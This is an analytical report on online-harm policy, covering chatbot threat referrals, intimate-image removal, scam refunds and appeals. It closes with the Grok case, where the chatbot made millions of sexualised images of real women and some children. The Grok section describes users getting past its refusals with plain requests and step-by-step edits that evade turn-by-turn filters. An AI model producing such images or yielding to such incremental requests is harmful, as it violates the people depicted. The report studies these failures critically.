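The best evidence, the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, is still not public. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give it to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner also asked for information about the conversations, opened an investigation in June when OpenAI did not comply, and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

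MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises OpenAI's motion to move the cases. OpenAI argues that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could explain what caused the attack are in Canada, where a Californian court can't summon them. It suits OpenAI to have other institutions examined, but its point about the witnesses is correct. A court might eventually decide who was negligent without being able to determine what would have happened otherwise.

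### Where to set the threshold

Before an attack, a company doesn't know which user to call the police about, so it has to choose a rule that applies to everyone whose conversations look similar. Suppose its systems flag 100,000 accounts, of which 10 belong to people who will attack somebody. The table compares three rules, using invented numbers.

| Rule | Accounts referred | Attackers among them | Attackers missed | Share of referrals that are right |
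|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 4 | 6 | 1 in 25 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 250 |
| Loose | 20,000 | 9 | 1 | 1 in 2,222 |

Moving from the strict rule to the middle one adds 1,900 referrals and flags four more attackers, or 475 referrals for each. Moving from the middle rule to the loose one adds 18,000 referrals and flags only one more. A referral gives the police a chance to intervene, but they won't necessarily prevent the attack. If they prevent a quarter of the attacks they hear about, the middle rule prevents two.

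The main argument for a lower threshold is the harm that a missed threat can do. Many people would accept 475 unnecessary visits to save a classroom of children. Giansante adds in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that a company which sets its own threshold, and faces no consequences for setting it badly, will tend towards doing nothing. Banks have a legal duty to report signs of money laundering, and health professionals have to report patients who seem to pose a serious threat.

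The comparison with psychiatrists and banks is useful, but neither is in quite the same position as an AI company. A psychiatrist has met the patient, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a text that may be fiction, a bad joke or somebody else's words. Canadian banks send their reports to a specialised agency, which analyses them before anything goes to the police. No such agency exists for chatbots, although Giansante mentions talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

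The most practical objection is police capacity. At ten hours per case, the middle rule would take 20,000 hours, the work of about 12 officers for a year. The loose rule would need nearly 120 officers. Officers who find nothing 249 times out of 250 may also stop looking carefully, like the person in Axelsson's study who learns to ignore the alarm.

Reporting could also harm the 1,992 people who weren't going to hurt anyone. OpenAI said it didn't report the account because "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for instance if police turned up unannounced. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, find the worry "not entirely unreasonable" but don't think a company should settle it alone. Police visits do sometimes go terribly wrong. In 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a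 wellness check.

Alerting police may also discourage people from telling chatbots about violent thoughts. Someone who would never act on such thoughts might tell a chatbot what they can't tell a person, and the chatbot can suggest a doctor. If users expect a visit from the police, some will say nothing and others will use an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody reviews their conversations. The most determined attackers may be among the first to switch, so the same threshold for alerting police would catch fewer of them. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

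Better information would help more than moving the threshold up or down. OpenAI knew what the attacker had typed, and the RCMP knew about the hospital visits and the guns. Suppose 40 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of harmless flagged users have a police record of that sort (these figures are also invented). Of the 2,000 people referred under the middle rule, about 23 would have such a record, and three of those would be attackers. That is roughly one in seven instead of one in 250, and the first step is only a database search. But a private company would be giving the police the names and conversations of nearly 2,000 harmless people, and the search would still miss the five of the eight attackers who have no such record.

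### Referrals since the attack

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day worldwide. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't give figures for earlier quarters, a breakdown by country or the number of arrests. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots. If so, far more than one in 250 must identify a real attacker, because at a rate of one in 250, 200 referrals would include less than one attacker on average.

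It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether alerting the police prevented an attack or was a false alarm, as a case in Brazil shows. Police there arrested a farmer who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and now wears an electronic tag and may not go near his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or his father may have been detained over something he would never have done.

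OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To help set a threshold, the reports would need to include how many accounts the systems flagged, how many of those went to reviewers, what the police found, and which attackers later turned out to have had accounts that nobody referred. The company has not committed to publishing any of this.

Canada may give chatbot operators less discretion over this decision. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require them to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour by their services and take emergency measures in a crisis, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). It would also create a regulator. But British Columbia's attorney general complained that the bill lacks a duty to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls,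 AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Owen and Hayes had warned against starting with such a duty. They argue that it would make companies watch and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits badly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that it applies only when harm is already close. The law professor Geist (2026) would start by requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Disclosure alone wouldn't have stopped the attack, but it would have let outsiders question the imminence rule before it failed.

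### When the user is the one in danger

Far more people talk to chatbots about hurting themselves than about attacking others. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week.

ChatGPT first responds to a person at risk by staying in the conversation, suggesting local crisis lines and encouraging them to contact somebody they trust. Parents can also link their account to their teenager's, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notification includes only the information parents need to keep their child safe. In the same April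 2026 post, OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults, who will be able to choose a trusted contact.

The threshold for these alerts to parents can reasonably be lower than for a referral to the police, because serious danger is more common among the people flagged here and a mistaken alert usually leads to an awkward conversation at home. But some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, or are telling a chatbot something they have good reason to hide from them, such as being gay. Leaving the details of the chat out of the alert reduces the risk to these teenagers but doesn't remove it. A teenager who feels betrayed by an alert may also find ways to prevent another.

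An alert has to get through several steps to reach a parent, and the weakest step may have little to do with AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software flags 80 per cent of teenagers in acute distress, reviewers confirm 80 per cent of those cases, and 30 per cent of the teenagers have accounts linked to a parent's. Alerts would then reach a parent in 19 per cent of cases. Perfect software would raise that to 24 per cent, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to 38 per cent. Common Sense Media's finding that the alerts did not work as intended suggests that real alerts also fail at some of these steps.

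When nobody has linked their account to the user's and the danger seems immediate, a company may only be able to alert the emergency services. Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicidal intent in posts in 2017, and Mark Zuckerberg said a year later that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. He did not say how many of them had been in danger or what happened to them afterwards. Following up is difficult because hospitals and families have every right to keep this information private, but without it nobody can tell whether the alerts save lives or mostly frighten people who needed a different kind of help.

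## Helping victims and correcting mistakes

After a platform deletes a sexual deepfake and bans the boy who posted it, the girl in the picture still has to face her classmates. Recovery includes getting images taken down and keeping them down, returning stolen money and accounts, and reversing platforms' mistaken post removals and bans.

### Removal at the victim's request

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has let people require platforms to remove intimate images of them, including deepfakes. The victim sends a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication and gives her contact details. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows about. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the law covers most websites and apps where users post content, and platforms that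 break it face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. People who post the images can also face criminal penalties.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day the duty began, and its chairman had already written to remind 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duty. A day later, Newsroom America reported warning letters to a dozen websites. These steps show that the agency is paying attention, but not how many requests platforms meet on time.

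The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to complain if the picture is still up 48 hours after they ask for its removal. A complaint can lead to a penalty for the company, but it doesn't take the picture down, so a victim whose request a website ignores may wait much longer than two days.

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that people can use false notices under the Take It Down Act to suppress lawful speech. A platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Unlike American copyright law, the Act doesn't let the person who posted the material send a counter-notice, or make people who knowingly lie in a notice liable for damages. Critics also point to Donald Trump's remark to Congress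 in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters reply that victims can't wait for a long investigation while strangers copy the picture. They also point out that the duty applies only to valid requests to remove intimate images published without consent, so a platform can refuse a politician's request to remove an unflattering but fully clothed photograph. This is a good answer for images that are obviously not intimate, but a weaker one for adult performers, because a moderator can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

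AI could make false notices a bigger problem. As an invented example, suppose a website receives 1,000 genuine requests in two days, and each takes two minutes to check. Two moderators could nearly manage that in two eight-hour days. If somebody uses a chatbot to send another 9,000 false requests, the website needs 21 moderators, or it can remove everything without checking. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices. That wouldn't stop someone with hundreds of email addresses, but it would give platforms a legal basis for ignoring the worst offenders.

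A wrongly removed picture is usually easier to restore than a victim's privacy, which is a reason to remove first and check afterwards. But that only works if the platform tells the person who posted the picture and gives them a way to object.

### Keeping an image down

A removal request deals with an image on one platform. To stop people from posting it again elsewhere, an adult can use StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images.) It works in four steps:

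1. The victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device calculates the picture's hash.
3. She sends only the hash to StopNCII, which passes it to the participating companies.
4. If somebody uploads a matching picture, the company checks whether it breaks its rules and can block it.

A victim can use an image removal service before anyone has posted the picture, for instance when a former partner threatens to. The picture never leaves her device, and the service receives only a hash, which is a code computed from the picture. The hash still needs protection. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AI can rebuild rough likenesses of faces from hashes.

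SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, OnlyFans and Microsoft's Bing among StopNCII's partners. People submitted the two million images, so the figure doesn't show how many uploads the partners have blocked. Google announced in September 2025 that it would start using StopNCII's hashes in its search engine within months. The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025) reported criticism of Google for taking so long, since StopNCII started in 2021.

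StopNCII's *FAQ* lists several limits of the service. StopNCII does not cover encrypted messages or companies that haven't joined, and a cropped or filtered picture may no longer match. For videos, it uses MD5, which matches only exact copies, so cutting one second from a video prevents a match.

A regenerated deepfake is a new picture with a new hash. If somebody uses an AI tool to make 100 different pictures of the same woman, she has to find and hash all 100. StopNCII accepts up to 20 at a time and doesn't allow additions to an existing case, so she would need to open five cases and may spend more time on this than the person who made the pictures spent making them.

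The victim also needs a copy of the picture, which someone who has only heard about a deepfake may not have. Platforms could help by sharing hashes of images they have already removed, which Meta planned to do through StopNCII. The schoolgirl would have to use a separate service for people who were under 18 in the picture, run by the American child protection centre NCMEC. It works in much the same way and has the same name as the law, Take It Down, although the service started first.

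### Ofcom's deadline for hash matching

Ofcom decided in May 2026 to recommend hash matching for intimate images. In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom says it wants companies to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The measure took effect on 30 September. Ofcom (2026) announced three weeks earlier that companies without hash matching would have to prove that they limited the spread of these images by equally effective means, or risk fines of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. It also promised to consult by the end of the year on a 48-hour removal rule like the American one.

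Ofcom is concentrating first on adult websites and messaging services. According to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October and opened investigations into two adult services, which it didn't name. Several of the 25 had taken steps to comply, and some were already adopting StopNCII. Ofcom also knew of several services that had blocked UK visitors instead, which makes it harder for people in the UK to see a British victim's intimate images but leaves them available abroad.

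Some survivors think the measure still leaves too much work to them, because they have to search for their own pictures. Ofcom responds in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* that a victim will need to report an image only once. That would be an improvement for someone who now reports the same file to ten companies, but a single report would cover only copies that still match, on services that use the list.

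### Refunds for bank-transfer scams

Lost money is easier to restore than lost privacy. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into transferring money to a fraudster. Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer approves the payment. The reimbursement scheme has more published evidence than any repair scheme for other types of online harm, mainly because of Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

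The victim's bank normally has to refund the victim within five business days, and then recovers half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim. If a victim loses £10,000 and the bank deducts the full £100, the victim gets £9,900 and each bank pays £4,950. Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, so someone who loses £200,000 could still be £115,000 short. But Frontier Economics found that the cap covers more than 99 per cent of eligible claims and more than 95 per cent of the money in them.

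Banks can refuse to reimburse scam victims who were too careless, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for them to resist. The reimbursement rule also excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

In the first 18 months of the reimbursement rule, banks returned 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible scams, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics found that when excluded payments are counted too, the share rose from 54 per cent before the rule to 65 per cent afterwards. This wider share ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because they record scams differently.

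Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams fell by about 21 per cent compared with 2023, or £73 million a year, after allowing for the usual summer peak. But UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded a 19 per cent rise in losses in 2025, to £576.4 million (Seers, 2026). Losses in the first half of 2026 were 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

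Much of the disagreement is about dates. Frontier Economics counts a scam when the customer makes the payment, and UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Somebody who put money into a fake investment in 2023 might not realise it was fake until 2025, and would then appear in UK Finance's figures for 2025. UK Finance (2026) objects that the other method misses slow scams, and Frontier Economics agrees that it can't yet judge them. The delay explains less of the rise in 2026, because by then more of the claims must have come from scams committed after the rule began. UK Finance's figures also include business and international payments.

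The best evidence that the rule reduced fraud is that the firms receiving the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate the most. Before the rule, banks that received stolen money generally paid nothing towards refunds. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23 per cent at most, and some didn't cut theirs at all. Unusually high rates often fall anyway, but firms also told the evaluators that the rule had prompted or sped up their new controls.

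Some fraudsters seem to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The rule also costs payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year in extra controls and administration. Subtracting those costs from the £73 million leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in transfers abroad, and also prevented a further £18 million of scams that victims hadn't yet reported, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

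Frontier Economics still thinks the overall effect is probably positive, because AI tools would otherwise have pushed fraud up. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. The evidence for the refunds is stronger than the evidence for the fall in fraud.

### Getting a stolen account back

Recovering a stolen account can be difficult because the thief usually changes the password, email address and phone number. The platform then has two people claiming the same account, and the thief has the newer details. New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about stolen Facebook and Instagram accounts in 2019 and 783 in 2023.

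Platforms look for evidence that an account thief is unlikely to have, such as a phone the owner has used for years, a backup code or a video selfie that matches old photographs. Google also accepts the old recovery phone number or email address for seven days after somebody changes it, which helps only owners who notice the theft within that time.

If account recovery is too easy, a thief can pretend to be the owner and take over an account without the password, but if it is too strict, real owners lose their accounts for good. AI makes this balance harder to strike because a thief can use a deepfake in a video check or have a chatbot write a convincing plea to the support team. The platform can reduce the damage by waiting a few days before it hands over the account and sending warnings to every address and device on file in the meantime.

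### Appeals and wrongful removals

Platforms also need a way to repair the harm they cause. When the father in San Francisco asked for his account back, Google reviewed its own decision.

The Digital Services Act lets users in the EU challenge a platform's moderation decision outside the company. The platform first has to explain its decision and accept free appeals for at least six months, and it can't leave those appeals entirely to software. If the user still disagrees, they can take the case to an out-of-court dispute body certified by a national regulator, normally at little or no cost. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

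According to the European Commission, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. People who go to a dispute body usually have a strong case, or at least think they do, so this rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are mistakes. It receives 800 appeals, 200 against mistaken removals and 600 against correct ones. It restores 160 posts, all of them wrongly removed. Its reversal rate on appeal is 20 per cent, although only 1 per cent of its removals were wrong, and 840 mistakes remain uncorrected. To estimate its real error rate, the platform has to recheck a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed.

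How quickly a platform can correct mistakes should affect how strict its filters are. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) tells companies that use hash matching for intimate images to consider how promptly they can reverse a wrong removal and whether it would deprive somebody of income or access to the service. A platform that can restore a post within an hour can reasonably let software remove it without waiting for a moderator. If an appeal takes three weeks, a moderator should probably review the post first, at least where a mistake could deprive someone of their living.

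### Learning from failures

A company can also use appeals and victims' reports to find out what went wrong earlier. Ofcom's draft guidance recommends checking images that users reported after hash matching missed them. If an image was on the hash list and the filter still missed it, the matching threshold may be too strict. The company can then test a looser one to see how many harmless images it would block.

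In the case of the schoolgirl deepfake, a reviewer might find that the classifier had mistaken her for an adult, that the reporting form had no category for deepfakes and that the moderator had deleted one copy but left four others. Each failure needs a different repair. Blaming the moderator would not fix the classifier or the form, and it might make other moderators less willing to admit mistakes.

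Companies sometimes change their guardrails after a disaster. Two months after the Christchurch attack, Facebook began suspending people from livestreaming for a single serious violation. But companies usually choose which incidents to investigate and how much to publish. If a company keeps a review private, others with the same weakness can't learn from it. A fix for one incident may also be too narrow to stop a slightly different one.

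### Do safety nets excuse weak prevention?

Protection against a loss can make people less careful to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. Bank customers might be more careless about sending money online if they expect a refund. Companies might also neglect prevention if a charity, a helpline or another company deals with the results.

There is little sign that refunds make customers careless. In the reimbursement rule's first 18 months, banks rejected only 3 per cent of scam claims because the customer had taken too little care. In FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, the Payment Systems Regulator reports that reimbursed victims felt more vigilant about fraud afterwards. However, banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove. Only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so carelessness could increase as more people learn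 of it.

Who pays for refunds affects how much a company gains by preventing scams. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bank's accounts receive £10 million from eligible scams in a year, and a new check costing £1 million would stop a third of that. Before the rule, the bank would have saved nothing by preventing those scams. Now it would save about £1.7 million in refunds, which is more than the check costs. Here the safety net strengthens the guardrail, and the large falls at the most exposed firms suggest that this has happened in practice.

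Social media and phone companies don't share the cost, although many of the scams start with them. Frontier Economics cites the regulator's figures showing that 69 per cent of scams by number, and 30 per cent by value, start on online platforms. Calls and texts account for another 12 per cent by number and 31 per cent by value. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, UK Finance calls for tougher fraud prevention duties for the largest platforms. Banks have an interest in this, but their own experience supports the proposal, since they improved most where failures became most expensive.

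Moral hazard is a more serious worry with intimate images. Victims do much of the work. They find the pictures, make the hashes and send the requests, while a charity runs the database. The American penalty applies when a platform removes an image late, but not when it lets thousands of people upload such images. Ofcom's measure is better designed in this respect because it also requires companies to prevent repeat uploads.

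None of this is a reason to offer victims less help. The girl in the deepfake had no influence over the platform's upload filter, so leaving her without support would punish her for the platform's failure.

### Where the comparison with natural disasters fails

Another view within trust and safety is that online harm, like flooding, cannot be entirely prevented, because any feature that lets people post something will attract abuse. Platforms could prepare for it as governments prepare for hurricanes, with emergency relief, money for rebuilding and work that reduces the damage next time. This view is a useful correction for companies that spend nearly all their safety budget on filters. It favours setting money aside for victims in advance and helping them before anyone has settled who was at fault.

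Online harm differs from natural disasters because people commit it, and the law can deter or punish them. Platforms also have far more control over their services than a government has over the weather. A company can remove a risky feature, as TikTok does with messages for under-13s. A town's relief fund doesn't make floods more likely, but the hope of recovering money can expose victims to more fraud. Fraudsters often contact people who have just lost money and offer to recover it for a fee.

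Hurricane relief also depends on seeing who needs help. A flooded street is easy to see, but someone whose partner has posted intimate pictures of them may be too ashamed to tell anyone. Relief also includes rebuilding, and some online harms leave nothing to rebuild.

| Harm | What others can restore | What they can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-transfer scam | Some or all of the money | The months spent trusting somebody who didn't exist |
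| Stolen account | Access, and often the contents | The privacy of messages the thief has read |
| Wrongful removal | The post or account | The audience for an event that is now over |
| Leaked identity document | A replacement with a new number | The secrecy of a face, birth date or old address |
| Sexual image | Control over some of the copies | The privacy lost to everyone who has seen or saved it |
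| Sexual abuse of a child | Safety and treatment | A childhood without the abuse |
| Death | Support for the family | The person's life |

Counselling, a supportive school and a conviction can make a great difference to a victim's life even when they can't undo the harm. But they take time, and some victims need help immediately. In 2022 Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old from Michigan, killed himself within hours of blackmailers threatening to share an intimate picture of him, so a 48-hour removal deadline would have come too late.

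## The Grok image case and what laws now require

In the last days of 2025, people on X found they could reply to a woman's photograph, ask the chatbot Grok to put her in a bikini, and have Grok's account post the altered picture in the same thread. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and owned X at the time. The case is unusually well documented and involves nearly every layer of defence, beginning with the model's refusals and ending with help for victims.

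### Safeguards before the surge

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy" mode for adult content on Grok's own website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics. On X, users increasingly asked Grok to undress people, and these requests escalated in December.

X had some safeguards. Its risk reports to the EU listed software that looks for rule-breaking posts, hash matching for known CSAM, StopNCII's hashes of intimate images, and labels for synthetic media. But hash matching can't catch a picture Grok has just made, because it isn't on any list yet, and a label does little to help the woman shown. The model's refusal was the layer that could have stopped these pictures, but AI Forensics found that users didn't need any tricks to get past it.

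*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The television station KEYT cites reports by The Information that X laid off half of an engineering team whose work included trust and safety, and that staff had worried Grok's image tool could spread illegal pictures. If those reports are right, staff saw the danger before it became a public scandal.

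Users outside the company raised the alarm first. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a later post admitting "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot will write an apology if asked, so these posts are poor evidence of what xAI's managers knew. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January after two members of parliament complained, and AI Forensics published the first large analysis on 5 January.

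### How many images there were

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports two estimates, one by The New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. With help from a company that collects posts from X, the newspaper counted 4.4 million images posted by Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The surge began after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. The newspaper used one AI model to pick out the images of women from a set of 525,000 and another to identify which of those were sexual, and people checked a selection. The reporters concluded that at least 41 per cent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

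CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from an 11-day period. Its AI-assisted count found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 per cent of the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, the full set would contain about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

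With a sample that large, chance could shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on just 101 images, so chance could put it between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

The definition matters more, because CCDH counted anybody in underwear, swimwear or a sexual pose, whether or not the person was real or had agreed to the picture. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number made without consent must be lower. That number is probably still very large, because AI Forensics found that 95 per cent of the posts calling on Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

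A separate count supports this scale. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day, or 160,000 in total. The newspaper's estimate works out at 200,000 a day. The methods and dates differ, but the results are close enough that a huge error in either is unlikely.

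### xAI's account

Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* quotes Musk as writing on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok: "Literally zero". He said that Grok only does what users ask and refuses anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company fixes this immediately. According to TechSpot, X's position was that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content faces the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

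Musk's denial may be literally true, because it covers only nakedness and many of the images CCDH counted showed people in swimwear or underwear. The hacking explanation is much less convincing, because a request as plain as "put her in a bikini" worked. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that xAI sued a man in July 2026 over sexualised images of adults and children that he had made with Grok. The lawsuit fits the company's view that users are responsible, but it depends on Grok having made sexualised images of children.

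### What xAI restricted, and whether it held

X's first step, on 8 January, was to limit image generation to paying users. Subscribers are easier to identify than anonymous users, and the number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics objected that X had started charging for the feature instead of removing it.

On 14 January, two weeks after the surge began, X announced broader limits. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the company's statement that it had stopped all users, paying or not, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X also blocked users from generating such images on its platform in places where they are illegal.

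The changes had a large effect on X itself. AI Forensics found that 53 per cent of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing around the turn of the year, and less than 10 per cent did by 13 and 14 January. The filter still had obvious gaps. Conger and colleagues found that after the changes, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The limits on the Grok account did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other wearing clothes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Grok made sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be chance with so few attempts. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in mid-January, the reporters had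 warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so refusing them was technically possible at the time.

The best evidence on how well the limits lasted comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). Between 19 February and 27 March, the researchers collected about two million public conversations with Grok, of which 51,477 included an image made by Grok. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which someone appeared to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One of the researchers checked them all and confirmed 1,526. That is 3.05 per cent of the conversations whose images were still available, or 2.94 per cent excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown.

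The 3 per cent figure doesn't show how many such requests Grok refused, so it can't be read as a miss rate. It also can't be compared directly with CCDH's 65 per cent, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. But the cases continued throughout the five weeks, so the January changes had not solved the problem.

Many users got the image they wanted through several small changes, such as opening two buttons, making a dress transparent or turning the person round. Others supplied one picture of a woman and another of an outfit. A filter that checks only the latest request may allow each of these. To catch them, it would have to compare the whole conversation with the finished picture, much as Anthropic's newer classifiers check a question and its answer together.

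Suspending accounts, a simpler layer, might have prevented many of the cases. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, and just 170 users were responsible for 56 per cent of them. If X had suspended each of those 170 after their first case, and they had not come back under other names, about 45 per cent of the cases would not have happened.

### What the people in the pictures could do

A woman pictured in one of the images could report it to X, but she had good reason to doubt this would help. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which X removed none of the sexual images reported as shared without consent within three weeks, but quickly removed similar material after copyright complaints.

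Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over pictures altered to show her in lingerie and without her hijab. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint. She alleges that after she reported the images, X hid them from her while everyone else could still see them. She went to the police, who advised her nine days later to make her account private. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, hiding the images only from her was worse than not responding, because she might have stopped looking for help.

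According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample remained on X on 15 January. People could still open images from some deleted posts through a direct link.

The American law requiring platforms to remove images within 48 hours came too late, because that duty began only in May. People in Britain could go to the police, the Revenge Porn Helpline or, if they were under 18, Report Remove. A group of women is seeking a class action against xAI in California, and a judge let them keep their names secret. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. Such cases may bring compensation, but probably years after the pictures spread.

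### One owner for the tool and the platform

Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that making and spreading such an image used to take: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it. On X, one public reply combined all four. An upload filter normally checks a picture between the last two steps, which were no longer separate.

In principle, a company that owns both the image tool and the platform should be better at preventing this. In the schoolboy example, the platform bans the boy but nobody tells the tool's maker. X and xAI, by contrast, could see a user's request, the picture, the account it targeted and the number of viewers. They could have refused the request, held the picture for review, cut off the user's access and deleted the copies without waiting for another company.

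However, the same managers decide how much to spend on each of those layers. If they want fast growth and provocative content, they may weaken both the model's refusals and the platform's moderation. That is a common-cause failure, even if the two systems share no software. On 6 January, at the height of the surge, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, so this doesn't prove that the company wanted them, but it shows why stopping the surge could conflict with other goals.

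Common ownership of an AI model and a platform mainly makes outside checks more important, because no second company has a reason to object. It doesn't explain the failure alone, since Meta and Google also run both AI models and enormous platforms, and their models refused Reuters' requests. Separate ownership wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem, because people can post pictures from independent nudification apps on X. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch says the problem on X goes well beyond Grok (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*).

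### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) then explained why it could not investigate the pictures people made with the separate Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, search results and pornography. The Act generally doesn't cover a chatbot when a man uses it in a private chat to make a non-pornographic bikini picture of a colleague, but it does apply if Grok posts the same picture on X.

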